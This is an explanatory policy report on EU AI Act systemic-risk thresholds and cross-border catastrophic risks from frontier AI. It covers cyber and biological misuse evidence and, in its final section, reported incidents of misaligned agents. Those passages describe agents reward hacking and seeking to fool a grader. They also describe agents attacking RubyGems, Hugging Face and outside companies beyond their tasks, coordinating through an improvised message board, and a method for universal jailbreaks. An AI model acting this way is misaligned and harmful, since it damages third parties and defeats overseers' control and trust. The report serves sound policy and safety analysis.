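# Cross-border catastrophic risks from frontier AI models and the thresholds for EU intervention

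## Systemic risk in EU law and the kinds of threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People use these models to write software, analyse data, operate computers and answer questions, but the same abilities can help someone attack a hospital's network or make a weapon. Companies sell access to the models over the internet, and some publish them for download, so a fault or misuse in one place can do harm in many countries at once. The European Union regulates these models under the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in every member state. Much of the Act's effect depends on thresholds, the points at which a model, risk or event is serious enough to require a response.

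### Models, providers and the AI Office

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as an architecture together with its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, such as an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on a GPT model. The four risk levels in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview apply to systems and their uses, so software that sorts job applications is "high-risk" even if the model inside it has modest capabilities. Systemic risk falls under the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products.

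The duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 3* defines a provider as the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU for distribution or use. The provider's home country does not matter, and most frontier companies are American.

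Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most advanced if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The AI Office is responsible for supervision. It is not legally separate from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and every reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can send it a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model.

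### The dates and the Code of Practice

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Providers of general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office spent the year in between receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce risk. It still prefers these talks to formal measures. Even so, Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began.

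For models already on the EU market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, a year later than for newer models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP. The delay probably matters little at the frontier, where providers replace their best models within months.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but, as the law firm Steptoe points out, did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changes one of the Act's definitions, "safety component", and adds two about company size, but leaves the 2024 definition of systemic risk unchanged.

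The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for those with the most advanced models. The third chapter's chairs say they drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

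The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they meet them. Signatories can rely on the Code as evidence, but according to a recital in the amending law (Official Journal of the European Union), codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach.

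### Article 3(65), clause by clause

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recounts how economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s and the crash of 2008 used it for the danger that one failure sets off others until a whole system breaks down. In this sense, the danger lies in the connections between institutions, whereas the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act starts from what the most capable individual models can do.

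The AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A very unlikely harm can therefore count if it is severe enough.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a broad reading of "specific" but conclude that the law supports a narrower one, under which the level of risk must be specific to these capabilities. For example, the risk is systemic if the best models give a would-be bioterrorist much more help than older models do. If the help is roughly the same, the risk is not systemic, even if the danger is high in absolute terms. Requiring a type of harm that only frontier models can cause would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.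 Nearly everything would qualify if "specific" covered any ability that frontier models have, such as writing text.

One awkward result is that a model can drop out of the most advanced group because its competitors improve, even though its own abilities and users stay the same.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people use them, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Reasonably foreseeable harm is enough. Hacker and colleagues trace the mention of the market to the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which permits laws for the internal market. A strict reader could conclude that only commercial damage counts. They argue for a wider view, in which fundamental rights are part of what makes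 up the EU market, though they admit that the wording does not settle the matter. The dispute hardly matters for a pandemic or a long power cut, because either would disrupt trade, but it matters a good deal for discrimination or false information.

The final clause requires a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider, through the companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products. A single flaw in the model can appear in every product built on it. The clause fits that kind of risk better than it fits a small group using one chatbot to plan an attack, but the Code treats both as systemic.

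The definition gives no number, so a provider cannot work out from the text how large an impact has to be before it is "significant". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". This flexibility is useful because the definition can cover abilities that nobody had thought to list in 2024.

The Act also refers to systemic risks "at Union level" without defining the phrase, notably in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate them. Article 3(65) sets no minimum number of affected member states, although the drafters set one elsewhere in Article 3, where one form of "widespread infringement" involves the same operator harming people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The natural reading is that the effect must be significant for the EU as a whole. A minor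 nuisance would not meet that test even if it reached all 27 member states, but a disaster inside one of them could if it were big enough to disturb the common market.

### Systemic, catastrophic and cross-border risk

Neither "catastrophic" nor "cross-border" appears in the definition of systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of extreme harm, such as mass death or the lasting collapse of services that people need to live. A risk is cross-border if the harm would reach more than one country, whatever its size. A systemic risk can be both, but it can also be much milder. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a copy of the Act's explanatory passage on systemic risk, range from major accidents to the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

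Criminals might use a frontier model that is very good at finding software flaws to lock the records of thousands of small firms across Europe, most of which restore their files from backups within a week. That risk is systemic, because it depends on an advanced capability and affects the market broadly, but it is not catastrophic. If a model gave a small group the expertise it lacked to make and release a contagious pathogen, the risk would be both systemic and catastrophic, and infection would spread the harm across borders. A gang that uses an old, freely downloadable model to defraud pensioners in five countries also causes cross-border harm, but the risk is probably not systemic, because the newest models add little to it.

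The Code lists several features that make a systemic risk worse: harm that develops faster than people can respond, that causes further harm, that is hard to reverse, or that a few actors can inflict on many others. Providers consider these features when they identify risks, but a risk can be systemic without any of them. A systemic risk is most likely to become catastrophic when several of them occur together.

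### The four risks that providers must always assess

Signatories of the Code search for systemic risks model by model. Whatever the search turns up, they must always assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The concern is a model that makes such weapons much easier to develop, obtain or use, or makes their effects much worse.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws.
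- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. One source is misalignment: the model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend.
- Harmful manipulation, the deliberate distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

The following sections cover the first three risks because they most readily combine extreme severity with spread across borders. Hacker and colleagues object that the list of four omits large-scale discrimination and systematic falsehoods, and that providers may in practice overlook whatever is not on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four.

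### Four meanings of "threshold"

People who argue about thresholds for frontier AI often mean different things by the word. It can refer to a test of which models carry extra duties, a limit at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, an event that a provider must report, or a legal condition for the Commission to act.

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
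| Classification test | Whether a model is among the most advanced; training compute above 10^25 operations creates a presumption | The provider, which must notify the Commission; the Commission can also classify a model itself | Extra duties: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| Developer's limit | The model's capabilities, sometimes with an estimate of risk | The provider, under its own safety framework | More safeguards, or a decision to delay, restrict or withdraw the model |
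| Reporting trigger | A serious incident in which the model played a part | The provider | A first report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Condition for intervention | Evidence of a breach or of a systemic risk; the test differs from power to power | The Commission | Anything from a request for information to a fine or a recall |

Developers set two kinds of limits. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a stated safeguard or duty applies, such as the ability to guide a novice through most of the work of making a weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. The Code requires signatories to set measurable capability tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It also allows them to add risk estimates.

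The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

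Meeting the classification test does not in itself restrict a model. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers had the extra duties. All three were lawfully on the EU market at the time. The test identifies models that need closer scrutiny, and for that purpose the Act's recital on thresholds, also on the Future of Life Institute's site, calls for "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. A predictor can be wrong about a given model. Hacker and colleagues argue that even a model with the highest capabilities should not be classified if near-perfect guardrails meant that it posed no systemic risk. To take a classified model off the market against its provider's will, the Commission has to use a separate power with its own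 conditions.

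## How misuse of a model can cause harm in many countries

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the clearest cases of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. Developers study such cases through threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, describes this in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as mapping the paths from a model to a severe outcome. In a typical path, someone gets access to a model, gains an ability from it and carries out an attack, then the damage spreads and defences fail to contain it. Each of these five steps can happen in a different country.

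### Access and open-weight models

Because people can use models online, the user, the provider and the victims can all be in different countries. Wherever the user lives, the provider can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and can close suspicious accounts, but determined users sometimes get round these controls. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The method worked against the best-defended systems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers also buy access from illegal resellers.

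Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run a copy on their own hardware, where the provider cannot see what they do. They can also retrain the copy to stop it refusing requests. Nobody can recall the copies, so if the Commission took such a model off the EU market, someone elsewhere could still use a copy against targets in the EU.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, which run only on servers that the provider controls, but the gap has narrowed. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI warned that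 its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026, so the gap could widen again.

A provider can try to make an open model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. AISI found that this method worked on open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection may not last if a user trains the model further.

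### Uplift, attack and spread

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what they could do with other available means, such as a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Hacker and colleagues rely on a similar comparison, between the newest models and older ones, to interpret "specific" in the AI Act.

A model might give a novice skills that only experts had, or help an expert work faster. So far, evidence from real cyberattacks points mostly to faster work. Martin reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but all of them exploited known weaknesses. The tools made attacks quicker, cheaper and more persistent, but gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker lacked before. Reports link one of these tools, Artex, to a break-in at the European Commission.

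Uplift at one step may not be enough for a plan to succeed if the other steps stay difficult. Suppose a plan has three independent steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is one in a thousand. A model that makes one step certain raises that chance tenfold, to one in a hundred, but 99% of attempts would still fail. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people try.

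A cyberattacker can reach a foreign target without leaving home. A biological attack has to start in a physical place, but an infectious disease then moves with travellers, and diseases of animals and crops can move with trade. By 11 March 2020, ten weeks after China reported the first cluster of Covid-19, the World Health Organization had counted cases in 114 countries. Most chemical attacks stay local because the poison does not reproduce.

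### How NotPetya spread in 2017

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 involved no AI, but it shows how shared software can carry an attack across borders. The American and British governments later attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers mainly targeted Ukraine. They broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hid destructive software in the program's updates. Many firms that paid tax in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, including the local offices of multinationals.

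NotPetya then copied itself from one computer to the next. One of its methods relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the fix. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others, so a single unpatched machine could expose a network in which all the others were up to date. The infection spread through companies' internal networks from their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the world within hours. Microsoft found infections in 64 countries besides Ukraine, including Belgium, Germany, Brazil, the United States and Russia.

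The software looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The American drug company Merck lost about $870 million. FedEx lost about $400 million through its Dutch subsidiary TNT Express, the French building-materials group Saint-Gobain about $384 million, and the Danish shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House put total losses at roughly $10 billion. That total would still fall short of the UK's official threshold for a catastrophic event, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as tens of billions of pounds in damage or more than 1,000 deaths.

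Breaking into M.E.Doc and building the malware took skilled people, but the malware then spread automatically. If a model could do the skilled part, many more groups could start an attack like this one.

### The UK institute's network test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test of how well models can break into a protected network by themselves. The test used Zero Energy, AISI's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted way in.

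The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The corporate, management and research parts of the network are separate, and the protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that monitors each computer for attacks. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and it received no help beyond this objective.

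| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models did original security research, testing ideas by experiment and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

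The results are a large advance on those of April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-defended real network. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. No human or AI security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked any patches issued since September. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended.

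The network also lacked the cloud services, real users and old, half-forgotten systems that most companies have. It is hard to say whether their absence helped or hindered the models, since old systems and careless users often give attackers an easy way in. Zorz adds that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance.

The lack of active defenders is probably the most important limit, but many real organisations would not have stopped the attack either. In an exercise, teams from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two critical-infrastructure organisations and gained deep control of both networks. Only one organisation detected and contained the first intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

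The security company Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra can therefore break into a good simulated network but still fail against the most difficult real targets.

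AISI did not measure how much the models would help human attackers, since none took part. But a model that needs only an objective could be an enormous help to someone who cannot hack at all. That person's main remaining obstacles would be the safeguards and finding a way into the target network. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk, a level that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

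### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A cyber range can be a realistic copy of a network because a real network is also software. Biological work requires hands, equipment and living cells, so a model's answers to written questions are a weaker guide to what someone could do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such help in a real laboratory, where 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

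The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory methods, and the people who judged their work did not know which group they were in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was far from statistically significant. There was no significant difference on any single task either, though 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

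The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it cannot rule out a smaller benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through each task's steps, even when they did not finish.

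In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice had often been wrong. The newer models they tested, from 2026, gave more accurate advice. Many people had attributed the null result to a lack of "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and a chatbot can't easily teach. If bad advice was also a cause, better models could remove part of the barrier without novices gaining more practical skill.

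*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers out of them.

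Models might give more help to a trained user than to a novice. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial has little bearing on what a graduate student could do with the same models. Someone with training can recognise a bad answer and already has some of the manual skill. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents by having them read real laboratory records and choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. This may be one way training helps, because an expert could give such hints and a novice probably could not.

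A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. The newer studies suggest that models provide more uplift than they did in mid-2025, but none of them measures completed laboratory work. This gap is a problem for regulators because a trial of this kind takes months to run and report. By February 2026, when Hong and colleagues published theirs, the models in it were no longer the best available.

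### Can defenders keep up?

The same models that find software flaws for attackers can find them for the people who write and maintain the software. Defenders have some advantages, because they can examine their own code before releasing it and one fix can protect every user. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a speech in which he said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

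*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, with no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, British officials still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

A patch protects only the organisations that install it. NotPetya spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, and the attacks the NCSC saw this autumn also used known weaknesses. Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Faster discovery therefore leaves slow organisations with more patches to install and less time to do it. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies'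 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A large software company might manage that, but a hospital that has to check each update against its medical equipment probably could not.

Connected devices are a particular problem because their owners often update them late or never. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) links newly discovered flaws in these devices to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

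The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stolen server. A bank needs approval from several departments before it lets an agent change its payment system, and it has to answer to its customers if something breaks.

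Defenders may have their best chance to prepare while a new ability exists only in closed models, because providers can give trusted defenders access first and keep safeguards on for everyone else. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one with similar cyber skills would appear between about March and June 2027. That delay is long enough to patch well-run networks, but probably not those of every hospital, water company and town hall in the 27 member states.

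Defence against a new disease is slow. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December, a record pace. AI could speed up vaccine design, but most of those eleven months went on trials and manufacturing.

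## How misaligned models and lost oversight can cause harm across borders

A model can break into a foreign company's computers without anyone asking it to. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. The models were working on assigned tasks but used means that nobody had approved. The explanation starts with how developers train models, and it does not require a malicious model.

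### How training can reward cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader, often a program, measures only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, if it checks whether repaired software passes a set of tests, a model can score just as well by rewriting the tests instead of repairing the software, and training then reinforces that behaviour.

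Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from about ten years ago in which the AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This did no harm because the player could not act outside the game. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser, can affect much more. If training has taught it to look for hidden answers, it may search any computer it can access, including other people's.

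OpenAI found signs of this in a training run that contributed to the model behind its worst incident. As training went on, agents more often searched for hidden files and grading code and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced these habits. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. That is plausible, but the order of events does not prove that the earlier behaviour caused the later behaviour.

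Developers also want persistent models, since hard tasks take many attempts. Persistence becomes a problem when a task has no solution. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying for a long time, then attacked one of the company's internal services in an attempt to get online.

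### Misalignment and loss of oversight

Misalignment concerns what a model pursues and by what means, while oversight concerns whether people can see what the model is doing and stop it. Alignment and oversight can fail independently. For example, if a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing, and a reviewer notices and rejects the work, the model was misaligned but oversight worked.

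People can also lose oversight of a model that is not misaligned. For example, a model might balance an electricity grid exactly as its operators ask, while over several years the staff forget how to do the job by hand. They could then no longer switch the model off safely, so a faulty sensor or a badly worded instruction could cause a long blackout, which could spread through linked grids to neighbouring countries. Speed can have a similar effect if a model makes thousands of changes an hour and people have time to check only a few.

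### RubyGems and a German wiki

Programmers around the world download Ruby code packages from RubyGems, a public repository. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx found in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) that AI agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it on 11 and 12 May 2026. RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and the researchers do not know whether the agents succeeded.

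Security companies that studied the attack in May could not work out its purpose. The agents had used the packages to fetch documents that were already public from the websites of London councils, including Lambeth and Southwark. In September, after the three researchers had traced the packages to OpenAI, the company confirmed that its agents were involved and called their tasks benign, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The agents were apparently doing web research. Kitts and colleagues could see only the public packages, not the agents' reasoning, so they could not say why the agents chose such a roundabout method.

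Closing sign-ups ended the flood, but on 18 June the agents uploaded another 83 packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI never filed the report the AI Act required.

OpenAI's agents also took over DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They left roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that they used the site as a message board.

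The damage in these cases was modest, but the RubyGems attack is troubling because it happened during an ordinary task, looking up council documents, which involved no instruction to attack anything. A model in a cybersecurity test has been told to attack something, so the risk that it will attack the wrong thing is obvious.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

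Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research later visited OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test began to communicate on an improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers, also took part.

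The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. They went to Hugging Face to look for other ExploitGym runs that would show how the grader worked. METR judges that learning about the grader was a stronger motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the flags were obtained.

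Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris, and developers worldwide download models from it. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and a user's account at another service. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released.

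Many of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but pressure from other agents was often enough to make them take part anyway. One paused over what it called "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then carried on when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

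OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the alert in July did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
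| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and responders found that an intruder had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and added protections, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's own team had detected and stopped it. OpenAI reported that the research model and related models had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found another version and shut that down too.

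OpenAI might have caught the attack with its monitors, which check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. The company uses them on many models but had not applied them to the tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what to look for, and monitors might do less well against unfamiliar behaviour. In another retrospective test, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The same model would therefore probably have behaved much better in a product than the July agents did.

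METR's account is the best independent evidence on the incident, but its researchers had only six days on site and relied on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to read most of the records. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's and Google's incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents found by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

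- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target of the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
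- An unreleased research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its task. It stopped when it recognised that they were real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic at first said that the models in the July cases attacked real targets because they mistakenly thought everything was a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes two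 faults in the model, "biased reasoning", because it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and "recklessness", because it kept going when someone might get hurt.

The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it looks, because the model carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

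Anthropic's cases were milder than OpenAI's in that Anthropic found no coordination between models, no concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. But like OpenAI, Anthropic learned of its cases from old records, long after it could have stopped the attacks.

On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model treated them as part of the exercise. The incident resembles the Opus 4.7 case more than the July attack, in which agents proceeded even though they recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

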